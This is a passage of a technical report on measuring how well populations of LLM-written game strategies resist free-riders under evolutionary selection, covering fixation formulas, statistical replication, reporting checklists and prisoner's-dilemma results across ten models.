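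Mutation keeps supplying free-riders even if selection removes them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues gave each agent a 0.25% chance per generation of switching disposition, or about 1.3 switches per generation among 512 agents. At β = 1, free-riders would still make up about 5% of the population if they always earned 0.1 less than cooperators, and about 29% if they always earned 0.01 less. Finding some free-riders at the end of a run with mutation therefore does not show that they have an advantage.

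The risk of a takeover also grows with each free-rider that arrives. If each has a 2.8% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches about half after 25 separate attempts. Without selection, it would reach about half after only eight. A claim that cooperation will last therefore needs an estimate of how often free-riders arrive.

### What the published starting mixes test

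Willis and colleagues used their balanced starting mix (4:4:4) to see how the three dispositions compete. They used the mix with eight aggressive agents (8:2:2) to see whether a population could escape an aggressive majority. Zúñiga Bolívar used the same mixes in both follow-up studies. Neither mix tests resistance to a rare free-rider.

The free-rider that defects in a tenth of its rounds spreads when it starts alone among cooperators. When there are four of them and eight cooperators, each free-rider totals 28.6 per round and each cooperator totals 31.8. A test that starts with a balanced mix would therefore show this free-rider declining, and would not reveal that it can invade.

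The 8:2:2 mix resembles the reverse test but is easier for cooperators. With ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, four cooperators (counting neutral agents) already earn more than the free-riders, while the lone cooperator in the reverse test has to survive until more cooperators appear by chance.

A brief search found no study that introduces a single free-rider into a cooperative population of LLM agents and then runs selection over generations. The closest is *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, which calculates the chance that a single agent running on one model takes over a population running on another, but the newcomer is not chosen for free-riding.

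Payne and Alloui-Cros put an agent that moves at random back into the population after each phase of one tournament. This tests repeated arrivals, but a random agent cooperates half the time and does not try to exploit anyone. They also ran the tournament only once, for five phases.

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), a language model rewrote the rules of a hostile group over 30 generations while that group played against cooperators. The hostile group held the cooperators' score at about 0.20. However, selection rewarded it for lowering that score, not for its own earnings, and the hostile agents were already a whole group at the start. In nine generations, syntax errors in the rewritten rules gave both groups a score of zero. Testers should log such failures separately, since a broken program can otherwise look like a collapse of cooperation.

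### Mutation bias and its control

If new agents write their own strategies, cooperation can rise or fall without any selection. In the best run of each model, Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. Part of the difference between the two models may therefore come from how they rewrite strategies rather than from how well their populations deal with free-riders.

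The arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues (October 2026) included a control condition without payments. In this condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. In the market that rewarded accuracy, an agent earned 100 units per answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one, and new prompts came only from the five most profitable agents.

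The control's accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise is statistically significant at the usual threshold on its own (p = 0.039), but not after adjustment for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.117). Without the control, the accuracy market's whole rise to 94% would have seemed to come from selection. The market ended significantly above the control (adjusted p = 0.041), so selection probably contributed. Token use in the same market rose from 312 to 443, but this rise was not clearly different from the control's.

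The control may exaggerate the bias in that market because it replaced more agents. About 19 newcomers entered per run in the accuracy market and 48 in the control, so the control's prompts were rewritten more. A better control would remove as many agents in each round as the matching selected run did.

For cooperation, a tester can build the same control in three parts:

- **Random selection.** The agents play and the tester records their payoffs, but picks parents and removals at random. Everything else stays the same, including the number of replacements per generation.
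- **Shuffled scores.** Vallinder and Hughes showed newcomers the survivors' scores along with their advice. A model can give more weight to the advice with the highest score, which is a form of selection. The control should attach the scores to the wrong survivors.
- **Fixed opponents.** The tester has the model rewrite the same strategies many times, then plays parents and offspring against an unchanging set of opponents. Vallinder and Hughes recommend a comparison of this kind, because an agent's generosity otherwise depends on who else is present.

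The last part should include both cooperative and selfish parents. A model that tends to write moderate strategies would make cooperators less cooperative and free-riders more cooperative. If each rewrite turned 2% of cooperators into free-riders and 6% of free-riders into cooperators, the population would eventually contain 25% free-riders under random selection. The benchmark for the selected runs would then be 25% rather than zero.

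Records from the selected runs can also separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. Suppose average cooperation against fixed opponents rises from 60% in one generation to 72% in the next, and the parents of the new generation averaged 64%, weighted by their number of offspring and with each survivor counted as its own offspring. Selection then added 4 points and rewriting added 8. This breakdown is an application of the Price equation.

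When the model rewrites agents, the tester also has to track ancestry and behaviour separately. The model could turn a free-rider's descendants into cooperators, and those descendants could then fill the whole population. A tester who tracked only ancestry would count this as a successful invasion, even though cooperation survived.

### Whether selection acts on deployed AI systems

Pilgrim and colleagues built their market so that selection would occur, but researchers disagree about whether it occurs among AI systems in use. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems outside the laboratory will eventually meet the conditions for natural selection, and that selection will favour selfish behaviour.

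Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that AI development looks more like domestication, in which people decide what gets copied. But they agree that if superintelligent systems reproduced without human supervision, competition among them could gravely endanger human societies.

In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they distinguish scenarios in which human breeders control reproduction from ones in which selection arises without human control. He puts current methods for improving prompts and models in the breeding category, because people set the benchmarks and control what gets copied. He recounts in *What Does AI Want?* that he later submitted a shorter version of his case to the same journal. Müller and colleagues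 replied that the threat is too grave to leave to intuition.

Whether free-riders spread depends less on who controls the copying than on what they reward. A user who keeps whichever agent earns the most for that user selects free-riders, just as blind competition would. Domestication protects cooperation when the person choosing the agents also bears the losses from free-riding, as a firm would if all the agents drew on its budget. Separate users of a shared resource each bear only part of those losses.

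Pilgrim and colleagues' results support this point. People set the payment rule and controlled the copying, yet accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, because payment didn't depend on accuracy. The experiment can't show that real markets work this way, since a customer who checked the answers would soon have dropped the inaccurate agents. Data on how often operators copy the prompts of higher-earning agents would help more than further argument about definitions.

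### Which rule resembles users switching assistants

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that players in the Moran process never decide to change strategy. The process was designed for biology, where offspring cannot choose their parents. Because removal is random, the agent with the highest payoff is as likely to be removed as the agent with the lowest. The process fits a market in which firms launch more copies of profitable agents while old ones expire at random.

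Keeping the top half is closer to what a provider does when it retires its weakest configurations after a review. It models individual users poorly, because they don't all see the same ranking or switch on the same day.

Imitation most closely resembles users switching assistants. Willis, Zhao and colleagues assume that users tell each other which model and disposition they use and how satisfied they are, but that users do not know which strategy their assistant follows. A user who switches to a peer's model and disposition therefore gets a new strategy from the same library rather than a copy of the peer's. They acknowledge that this setup leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs.

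The usual setting, β = 1, is less realistic. Users switch to the other assistant half the time when it is equally good, and more than a quarter of the time when it is as bad as possible. Willis, Zhao and colleagues chose this value as a standard moderate setting and did not estimate it from behaviour.

A tester could subtract a switching cost from the payoff gap in the formula. Suppose β is 10 and one assistant earns 0.1 more than another. Without a switching cost, users of the worse assistant switch with probability 0.73 and users of the better one with probability 0.27. A cost of 0.3 lowers those probabilities to 0.12 and 0.018. Switching becomes rarer, but moves to the better assistant are 6.6 times as likely as moves to the worse one, up from 2.7. Whichever type earns more, free-riders or cooperators, would therefore take longer to spread but be less likely to die out by chance.

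## Measuring robustness and its uncertainty

A population can look robust by one measure and fragile by another. For example, free-riders may rarely take over but do severe damage when they do, or they may spread easily but do little harm. Testers therefore need several measures, and enough independent runs to judge whether the results are due to chance.

### How often free-riders take over

The takeover rate is the share of runs in which the free-rider's descendants fill the whole population. The tester compares this rate with the neutral benchmark, 1/12 for one free-rider in a population of twelve, to see whether selection favors or opposes the free-rider.

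A handful of runs can't show that the takeover rate is below this benchmark. Without selection, a lone free-rider fails to take over with probability 11/12, so all five runs in a set would end without a takeover 65% of the time, or (11/12)⁵. It takes 35 runs for that probability to fall below 5%, to 4.8%.

Even 35 runs are usually too few, because a single takeover prevents the tester from rejecting neutrality. The fixation formula gives ChatGPT-4o's free-riders a 2.8% chance of taking over in each run, a third of the benchmark, but 35 runs would still include at least one takeover 63% of the time. With 108 runs, a tester can reject neutrality after as many as four takeovers, and would do so about 80% of the time for ChatGPT-4o's free-riders.

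If no takeover happens in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, or 0.6% for 500 runs. When takeovers do occur, the standard error of their rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 runs, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for a rate of 50% and 0.6 points for a rate of 2%. With 100 runs, it is 5 points for a rate of 50%.

Some researchers ignore these margins when interpreting their results. Zúñiga Bolívar started populations with eight aggressive agents out of twelve. For all twelve combinations of model and prompt, the population became entirely aggressive less than 67% of the time, which Zúñiga Bolívar took as a sign of resistance. But the highest rate was 65%, within one standard error of the 67% benchmark, and Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that aggressive agents had roughly no disadvantage in that case.

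The takeover rate also doesn't count runs in which free-riders settle into a steady minority, so a tester should record their average share at the end of each run.

### The invasion threshold and the time until takeover

The invasion threshold is the largest group of free-riders the population can withstand. It exists only when both margins, a − c and d − b, are positive, and it becomes unreliable when they are small.

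Willis and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in noisy games under the Self-Refine prompt. Cooperators earned 2.05 with each other (a) and 1.98 against free-riders (b), while free-riders earned 2.02 against cooperators (c) and 1.95 with each other (d). The margins are a − c = 0.03 and d − b = −0.03, so cooperators lead by 0.03 at every mix and there is no threshold. If free-riders had earned 1.99 with each other instead of 1.95, there would be a threshold at 75% free-riders. A tester should therefore publish both margins next to the threshold, with a range for each.

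The time until takeover is how long an operator has to notice an invasion and stop it. The usual measure is the average number of replacements between the free-rider's arrival and the removal of the last resident, counting only runs in which the free-rider took over.

A short takeover time does not mean that the population is vulnerable. With the ChatGPT-4o payoffs and twelve agents, a lone free-rider that takes over needs 113 replacements on average, compared with 132 without selection. Selection works against this free-rider, so its successful takeovers tend to be quick. A lone cooperator that takes over a population of free-riders also needs 113 replacements on average, although it succeeds three times as often.

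Takeover times also depend on the starting mix. The sample run that Willis and colleagues print reached an all-aggressive population after only 29 replacements, but it began with eight aggressive agents. Leaving out any runs that hit the generation limit makes takeovers look faster than they are, so the tester should report how many runs were unfinished.

### The Index of Differential Capabilities

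Zúñiga Bolívar introduced this index to compare how well a model's aggressive and cooperative strategies perform. It is the mean aggressive payoff divided by the mean cooperative payoff, where each mean gives equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents:

ICD = [u(A,A) + u(A,C) + u(A,N)] / [u(C,A) + u(C,C) + u(C,N)]

Here u(A,C) is what an aggressive strategy earns per round against a cooperative one, and so on. For GPT-5.4 Mini under the Default prompt, the index is

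(1.017 + 1.079 + 1.073) / (1.074 + 3.000 + 2.900) = 3.169 / 6.974 = 0.454.

This model's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Zúñiga Bolívar reads any value below 1 as a cooperative advantage.

That reading fails when free-riders are rare, because they hardly ever meet each other. For example, the invented free-rider from the last section defects in a tenth of its rounds against cooperators. This example assumes that neutral agents behave exactly like cooperators.

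| | Against free-riders | Against cooperators | Against neutral agents | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider earns | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.47 |
| Cooperator earns | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.90 |

A lone free-rider earns 3.2 while the cooperators around it earn about 3.0, so it invades, even though the index of 2.47/2.90 = 0.85 suggests that cooperators are safe. The index is low only because free-riders do badly against each other, which doesn't matter until there are several of them.

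The index can also hide differences that affect which strategy wins. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score almost the same under the Prose prompt, at 0.825 and 0.822. Yet starting from equal shares, GPT's populations ended all aggressive in 12% of runs and Gemini's in 24%. GPT's cooperators earned 0.41 more against aggressors than aggressors earned among themselves, while Gemini's earned 0.31 less. The index averages this difference away. It fairly summarizes how well a model writes each kind of strategy, but the invasion margin is a better measure of resistance.

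### Welfare efficiency as free-riders increase

Welfare efficiency measures damage. If U is the total payoff of the group,

Ũ = (U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min),

where U_min and U_max are the lowest and highest totals that the game allows. To see how it falls as free-riders become more common, Willis, Zhao and colleagues drew groups with every possible mix of Collective and Selfish strategies. They played 200 freshly drawn groups for each mix.

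High efficiency doesn't show that free-riders are earning less than contributors. The common-fund game doubles contributions and shares them equally among all players. If three players in a group of four each contribute their whole endowment of 1 unit and the fourth contributes nothing, efficiency in that round is 75%, but the free-rider earns 2.5 units and each contributor earns 1.5.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues rescale welfare into an efficiency score so that they can compare games directly, but a score of zero corresponds to different outcomes in different games. In the common-fund game, efficiency is 0 when everyone defects. In their threshold game, each player may give up 1 point, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group does so. Efficiency there is 0 when the group falls one contributor short, because the contributors then give up their points for nothing. Universal defection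 scores 14% in a group of four and 24% in a group of 64. Universal contribution scores only 71% and 75%, since half of the contributions are unnecessary. An efficiency of 24% could therefore mean that cooperation has collapsed completely in the threshold game but that some survives in the common-fund game. Any plot of efficiency should mark the value for universal defection.

Efficiency can rise while the share of agents labelled cooperative falls. In the game with a shared stock, Willis, Zhao and colleagues raised the selection strength β from 1 to 4 for groups of four. The share of agents labelled Collective fell from 56% to 12%, but efficiency rose from 91% to 94%. Selection had favoured Gemini's Selfish strategies, which did well in small groups even with each other. The labels come from the prompts, so a fall in the Collective share doesn't always mean that cooperation fell.

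Mean efficiency can also be misleading. If half of the groups cooperate fully and half collapse, the mean is 50%, although no group is near 50%. The tester should therefore show the spread across groups.

### Survivors and discarded agents

When a design keeps only the top half of each generation, as in Vallinder and Hughes's Donor Game study, a tester can compare the surviving agents with the discarded ones. The generosity gap is the average share of resources that survivors gave away minus the average share that discarded agents gave away. A negative gap means that less generous agents tend to survive, and this warning sign can appear long before any takeover by free-riders.

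The same comparison for payoffs is nearly useless, because the rule selects survivors by payoff. Even if payoffs were pure luck and followed a bell curve, the top six of twelve agents would earn about 1.5 standard deviations more than the bottom six.

The generosity gap has the opposite problem, since it is small when free-riders are rare. If eleven agents give away 60% and the one free-rider gives nothing but survives, the gap is only −10 points. Ordinary variation can easily produce a gap that large. If agents' giving varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, two random groups of six would typically differ by about 12 points. To check for this, the tester can pick six "survivors" at random in each generation, recalculate the run's average gap, and repeat this a thousand times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one.

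### Cooperative outcomes lost to noise

Zúñiga Bolívar measures how mistakes affect cooperation by running the balanced starting mix with and without noise, which flips 10% of moves. The measure is the share of runs that end all cooperative without noise minus the share that do so with noise.

This difference counts a shift from cooperative to neutral outcomes as a loss, even when free-riders gain almost nothing. Under the Default prompt, Willis and colleagues found that noise cut ChatGPT-4o's cooperative outcomes by 11 points, from 53% to 42%, but raised all-aggressive outcomes by only 2 points. For Qwen3-Max, Zúñiga Bolívar reports a somewhat larger loss of 18 points, but a rise in all-aggressive outcomes from 1% to 44%. The rise in all-aggressive outcomes is therefore the better measure of resistance to free-riders.

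Zúñiga Bolívar had the models write separate strategies for the noisy games, so the difference between the noisy and original games reflects new strategies as well as mistakes. Playing the original strategies with noise would isolate the effect of the mistakes.

A difference between two rates is less certain than either rate. For rates near 50%, its standard error is 3.2 percentage points with 500 runs per condition and 7 points with 100. With 100 runs, noise seemed to increase cooperative outcomes for Gemini 3.1 Pro under the Default prompt, but with 500 it reduced them by 6 points.

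### What counts as one observation

These standard errors measure only the variation due to chance in the selection process. Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 simulations per condition all used the same library of 75 strategies, so the sample size for a claim about the model is one library.

Suppose a model's true takeover rate varies from library to library with standard deviation s. If a tester uses L libraries and runs n simulations on each, the standard error of the average rate is roughly

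√(s²/L + p(1 − p)/(Ln)).

More simulations shrink only the second term. With p = 10% and s = 5 points, 500 simulations on one library give a standard error of 5.2 points. Spreading the same 500 simulations over ten libraries reduces it to 2.1 points.

This could change published conclusions. Zúñiga Bolívar found that populations became entirely aggressive in 9% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1% for Qwen3-Max, a difference of 5.9 standard errors. If s were 3 points, the same difference would be only 1.8 standard errors. Neither of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies resampled libraries, so s is unknown. The results therefore show that these two libraries differ, but only suggest that the models do.

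Pilgrim and colleagues rightly based their main tests on ten runs per condition rather than on the 1,751 agents their experiment produced, because agents in the same run inherit from each other. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder. Treating those agents as twenty independent observations would have counted one lucky prompt twenty times. Vallinder and Hughes started each run with newly written strategies, so their runs are also proper units of analysis. They report that cooperation depended on which strategies the model happened to write at the start.

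To resample libraries, a tester can:

1. generate several complete libraries separately, with the same model version, prompt and settings;
2. run the tournament and the simulations on each library;
3. calculate each measure once per library;
4. report the average and the spread of those values, and use them as the data for any test between models.

Five libraries per model is a sensible minimum. With three, a two-sided rank test can't reach the 5% level, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With five, that value is 0.008, low enough to stay significant after a correction for six comparisons. A library of 75 strategies costs only about $1.70 at the price Zúñiga Bolívar paid for those from the Chinese models.

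If the tester can't generate new libraries, they can draw 25 strategies with replacement from each disposition's existing 25, recalculate the payoffs and the takeover probability, and repeat this a thousand times. This bootstrap needs few new matches, but it can't include strategies the model could have written but didn't. A type of free-rider that the model writes once in 25 attempts on average is missing from about 36% of libraries of 25.

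A large set of strategies helps in estimating uncertainty. Willis, Zhao and colleagues generated 512 strategies per model and disposition for each game, enough for twenty separate libraries of 25. However, their repeated draws share strategies. In an all-Collective group of 256, every draw uses half of the set, so the spread between draws understates how much results could differ with a new set.

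### Many comparisons and near-ties

Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. If the models were identical and the tests independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, multiplied the p-value for the control's rise in accuracy by three because it was the tenth smallest of twelve.

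The correction has to cover every comparison the tester looked at, including those left out of the paper. Correcting six tests between single libraries doesn't fix the unit of replication, because each test still compares only one library with another.

Counting which outcome came first in each condition turns small differences into apparent findings. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. In one of the other two, neutral won by 4 runs out of 500. The standard error of a lead between two outcomes in the same set of runs is

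√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n),

which is 4.4 points when each has 49% of 500 runs. A lead there needs to be about 9 points before it stands out from luck. Of the ten cooperative leads, three clearly pass, at 15, 17 and 44 points. The other seven are 8 points or less.

*Not a Monolith* compares such counts for Chinese models (six of twelve) and Western models (nine of twelve) and finds no significant difference (p = 0.21). Zúñiga Bolívar calls this test coarse because each model appears in three combinations. The corrected count for the Western models is ten, which would lower the p-value to 0.08 but leave the test just as coarse.

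When cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically, the tester should combine their outcomes and report how often free-riders win. When they differ, the tester should decide before the runs how large a lead would matter and count any smaller lead as a tie.

### Reporting checklist

A published test should give:

- the resident, the free-riders, their starting share, the model versions, the prompts and the selection rule;
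- the number of libraries and the number of simulations on each, and which of the two the standard errors reflect;
- the takeover rate with its confidence interval and neutral benchmark, and the number of unfinished runs;
- the full payoff table, both margins, and the invasion threshold if there is one;
- welfare efficiency at several free-rider shares, with the value for universal defection;
- the free-riders' takeover rate with and without noise, using the same strategies;
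- every comparison made, the correction used, and the smallest difference that the tester decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

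## Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Three studies have run the same evolutionary test on a total of ten language models. According to their published payoffs, a single free-rider using a model's average aggressive strategy would earn less than the cooperators around it, for every model and prompt tested. This resistance to free-riders weakens when agents make mistakes, and for some models and prompts, free-riders that start as the majority usually take over.

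### Takeovers in ten models

Willis and colleagues designed the test in 2025 and ran it on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the test in May 2026 on four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in August 2026 on four models from Chinese companies.

The table gives the percentage of simulations that ended with only aggressive agents when agents made no mistakes. Of the twelve agents, four were aggressive at the start in the columns marked "4" and eight in those marked "8", so chance alone would give 33% and 67% respectively. Each figure comes from 100 simulations for the two older models and 500 for the others.

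| Model | Default, 4 | Prose, 4 | Self-Refine, 4 | Default, 8 | Prose, 8 | Self-Refine, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 13 | 19 | 66 | 35 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 14 | 16 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 23 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 19 | 27 | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 12 | 4 | 22 | 46 | 28 |
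| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 13 | 16 | 37 | 48 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 14 | 12 | 19 | 36 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 18 | 13 | 17 | 57 | 38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 21 | 23 | 45 | 70 | 55 |

With four aggressive agents at the start, all thirty figures are below 33%. With eight aggressive agents, only the figure for GLM-5.1 under the Prose prompt exceeds 67%, by less than two standard errors.

The prompt matters at least as much as the model. For all eight newer models, the Default prompt gave the lowest figure from both starts, so a tester who used only that prompt would have seen each model's best result. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive majority took over in 12% of runs under the Default prompt and 59% under Self-Refine. That gap is wider than the gap between any two newer models under the Default prompt.

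Most other runs split fairly evenly between all-cooperative and all-neutral endings. The clearest exception is GPT-5.4 Mini with Self-Refine, where 70% of runs from the equal start ended all cooperative and 26% all neutral.

From the equal start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost the same results under the Default prompt, and Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the basic strategic disposition of Anthropic's models is stable across generations. The results from the other start don't support this, because an aggressive majority took over in 36% of runs with the older model and 12% with the newer one, a difference of almost five standard errors. The older model's aggressive strategies earned 1.56 per round with each other and the newer model's earned 1.00, a difference that matters most when aggressive agents are common. ChatGPT-4o coded the older model's strategies while Claude Sonnet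 4.6 coded its own, so the change may not come from the models' dispositions at all.

### The chances of a single free-rider

None of the simulations in these studies began with a single free-rider, but the payoffs are enough to calculate how one would do. The next table applies the invasion margins and the fixation formula to the May 2026 results, treating neutral agents as cooperators. The neutral benchmark is 8.3% when one of the twelve agents starts as a free-rider and 67% when eight do.

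| Model and prompt | Invasion margin (a − c) | Opposite margin (d − b) | One free-rider takes over, formula | Eight take over, formula | Eight take over, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | 1.09 | −0.89 | 0.2% | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose | 1.08 | −0.27 | 0.9% | 33% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Self-Refine | 0.18 | −0.34 | 5.3% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | 1.76 | −0.01 | 0.1% | 26% | 24% |
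| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 0.78 | 0.31 | 3.4% | 64% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Self-Refine | 0.71 | 0.02 | 3.4% | 55% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Default | 0.60 | −0.41 | 2.4% | 42% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Prose | 1.01 | 0.31 | 2.3% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Self-Refine | 0.28 | −0.10 | 5.3% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | 1.92 | −0.06 | under 0.1% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | 0.52 | −0.41 | 2.6% | 43% | 46% |
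| GPT-5.4 Mini, Self-Refine | 1.42 | −0.28 | 0.2% | 22% | 28% |

The invasion margin is positive in all twelve cases, and a lone free-rider always does worse than chance. The formula's estimates are within about six points of every simulated result for eight free-riders and within three points for four, so they are probably close for one free-rider too.

In three cases the opposite margin is also positive, meaning that a large population of free-riders would resist a lone cooperator. In a large population, free-riders would earn more than cooperators once their share exceeded 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with the Prose prompt, and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Self-Refine. The margin in the Self-Refine case is so small that a change of 0.02 in either payoff would remove it.

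These three cases could not have been identified from the simulated takeovers alone. Eight free-riders took over about as often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 Self-Refine (59%) as with Gemini 3.1 Pro Prose (60%), but for different reasons. Claude's cooperators earned more than its free-riders at every mix of the two, but by so little that chance and the free-riders' head start usually decided the outcome. In a much larger population, Claude's cooperators would win from almost any starting mix, whereas Gemini's free-riders would persist if they started above their threshold.

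Gemini 2.5 Flash's Prose cooperators did poorly both with each other, earning only 2.57 per round, and against aggressive agents, where they earned only 0.99 to the aggressors' 1.80. That 0.99 is slightly less than mutual defection pays. When only one agent defects, it earns 5 points more than the other, so the gap of 0.81 per round means that aggressors exploited cooperators more often than the reverse, by about 16% of all rounds.

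Zúñiga Bolívar's payoffs for the Chinese models lead to similar conclusions. The invasion margin is positive in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, from 0.52 to 2.00, and the formula gives a lone free-rider at most a 3.7% chance of taking over. Free-riders also resist a lone cooperator in four combinations: GLM-5.1 with Prose (0.37) and Self-Refine (0.04), DeepSeek V4 Pro with Prose (0.14), and Qwen3-Max with Default (a negligible 0.001). The formula is less accurate for DeepSeek with Prose. It predicts that eight free-riders take over in 58% of runs, but they did so in 48% of the simulations. Neutral agents there were harder to exploit than cooperative ones, so treating them as cooperators overstates the free-riders' chances.

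The six combinations that Willis and colleagues tested also have positive invasion margins, so all thirty combinations do. But these margins cover only cooperative residents, and many populations ended up all neutral. Neither 2026 study reports what neutral agents earned with each other. Under the Default prompt, neutral agents cooperated with each other in at least 88% of rounds, so they must have averaged at least 2.77. No model's aggressive strategies earned more than 2.40 against them, so neutral residents also resist invasion under that prompt. Whether they do under the other two prompts is an open question.

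### The effect of Self-Refine

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy reduced the invasion margin for all ten models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 1.09 to 0.18, and the Index of Differential Capabilities rose from 0.605 to 0.913. A lone free-rider's chance of taking over rose from 0.2% to 5.3%.

Claude's revised strategies did better because they were less aggressive. Under the Default prompt, the cooperation rate was 56 percentage points higher for cooperative strategies than for aggressive ones. Self-Refine reduced that gap to 16 points. The revised aggressive strategies earned 2.82 per round against cooperative ones, up from 1.89, and 2.43 against each other, up from 1.00.

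A takeover under Self-Refine would therefore do less damage, with agents losing about a fifth of what cooperators earn together, instead of two-thirds under the Default prompt. But the smaller loss doesn't make up for the higher risk of a takeover. The expected loss, which is the chance that a lone free-rider takes over multiplied by the loss per agent, is 0.030 points per round under Self-Refine and 0.004 under the Default prompt.

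With ChatGPT-4o, Self-Refine made free-riders better at entering a population but worse at keeping it. It cut the invasion margin from 0.91 to 0.42 and the opposite margin from 0.26 to −0.33. Aggressive agents that started with eight of the twelve places took over in 49% of runs, down from 66%.

For GPT-5.4 Mini, the revision made little difference to how aggressors fared. They still earned only 1.43 against cooperators, and all-aggressive endings from the equal start rose from 2% to 4%. The model reached its 70% rate of all-cooperative endings mainly because cooperators displaced neutral agents, whose share of endings fell from 45% to 26%. That rate is therefore weak evidence that these cooperators are especially resistant to free-riders.

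### The effect of mistakes

All three studies also included a noisy version of the game, in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping. How much the flips lower scores depends on how players react. Two players who always try to cooperate would average 2.89 per round. Two Tit-for-Tat players copy each other's mistakes, so in the long run all four outcomes are equally common and they average 2.25. Two players who never forgive a defection soon try to defect in every round, and average 1.29.

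Willis and colleagues are the only ones to publish payoffs for noisy games. The table gives each figure without noise and then with it.

| Model and prompt | Cooperators with each other | Free-rider against cooperators | Invasion margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 3.00 → 2.62 | 2.09 → 2.17 | 0.91 → 0.45 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 2.82 → 2.74 | 2.29 → 2.53 | 0.53 → 0.21 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Self-Refine | 2.99 → 2.61 | 2.57 → 2.47 | 0.42 → 0.14 |
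| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 2.99 → 2.07 | 1.42 → 1.45 | 1.57 → 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.64 → 2.51 | 2.24 → 2.42 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Self-Refine | 2.86 → 2.05 | 2.18 → 2.02 | 0.68 → 0.03 |

Noise cut every margin by at least half. The most extreme case was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Self-Refine, whose margin fell from 0.68 to 0.03. By the formula, that drop raises a lone free-rider's chance of taking over from 2.3% to 7.8%, almost the 8.3% it would have by luck alone.

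Willis and colleagues' explanation that free-riders' defections can be mistaken for accidents fits the Prose results, where the margin fell mostly because free-riders earned more against cooperators. With the other two prompts, the margin fell mostly or entirely because cooperators earned less with each other. Under Self-Refine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's free-riders earned less than they did without noise, but the cooperators' earnings fell five times as much. To protect cooperation from free-riders in a noisy setting, a designer may therefore need to start with how cooperators treat each other's mistakes.

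The newer models have the same weakness. In all 24 of their combinations of model and prompt, noise made all-aggressive endings from the equal start more common. In six of them, aggressive agents took over more often than the 33% expected by chance, by more than two standard errors:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro with Default (42%), Prose (40%) and Self-Refine (38%);
- Qwen3-Max with Default (44%);
- GLM-5.1 with Prose (41%);
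- Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prose (40%).

Qwen3-Max's Default result changed the most. If the cooperators it wrote for noisy games are as unforgiving as its original ones, one mistake would end cooperation between two of them, but nobody has published the payoffs needed to check this. Without those payoffs, it is also unclear whether a lone free-rider could invade any of the newer models' populations when agents make mistakes.

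When runs with noise started with an aggressive majority, between 52% and 80% ended with only aggressive agents. In the May study, Zúñiga Bolívar writes that two of the twelve Western combinations exceeded the 67% benchmark, but the paper's results show three. The third is Gemini 3.1 Pro with Prose, at 70%. Among the Chinese models, six of twelve combinations exceeded the benchmark.

Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that noise reduced all-cooperative endings by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rightly does not treat the smaller drop as an established improvement. Noise also increased all-aggressive endings, in which free-riders take over, and here the newer model did worse. Averaged over the three prompts, the increase was 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

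### When models choose every move

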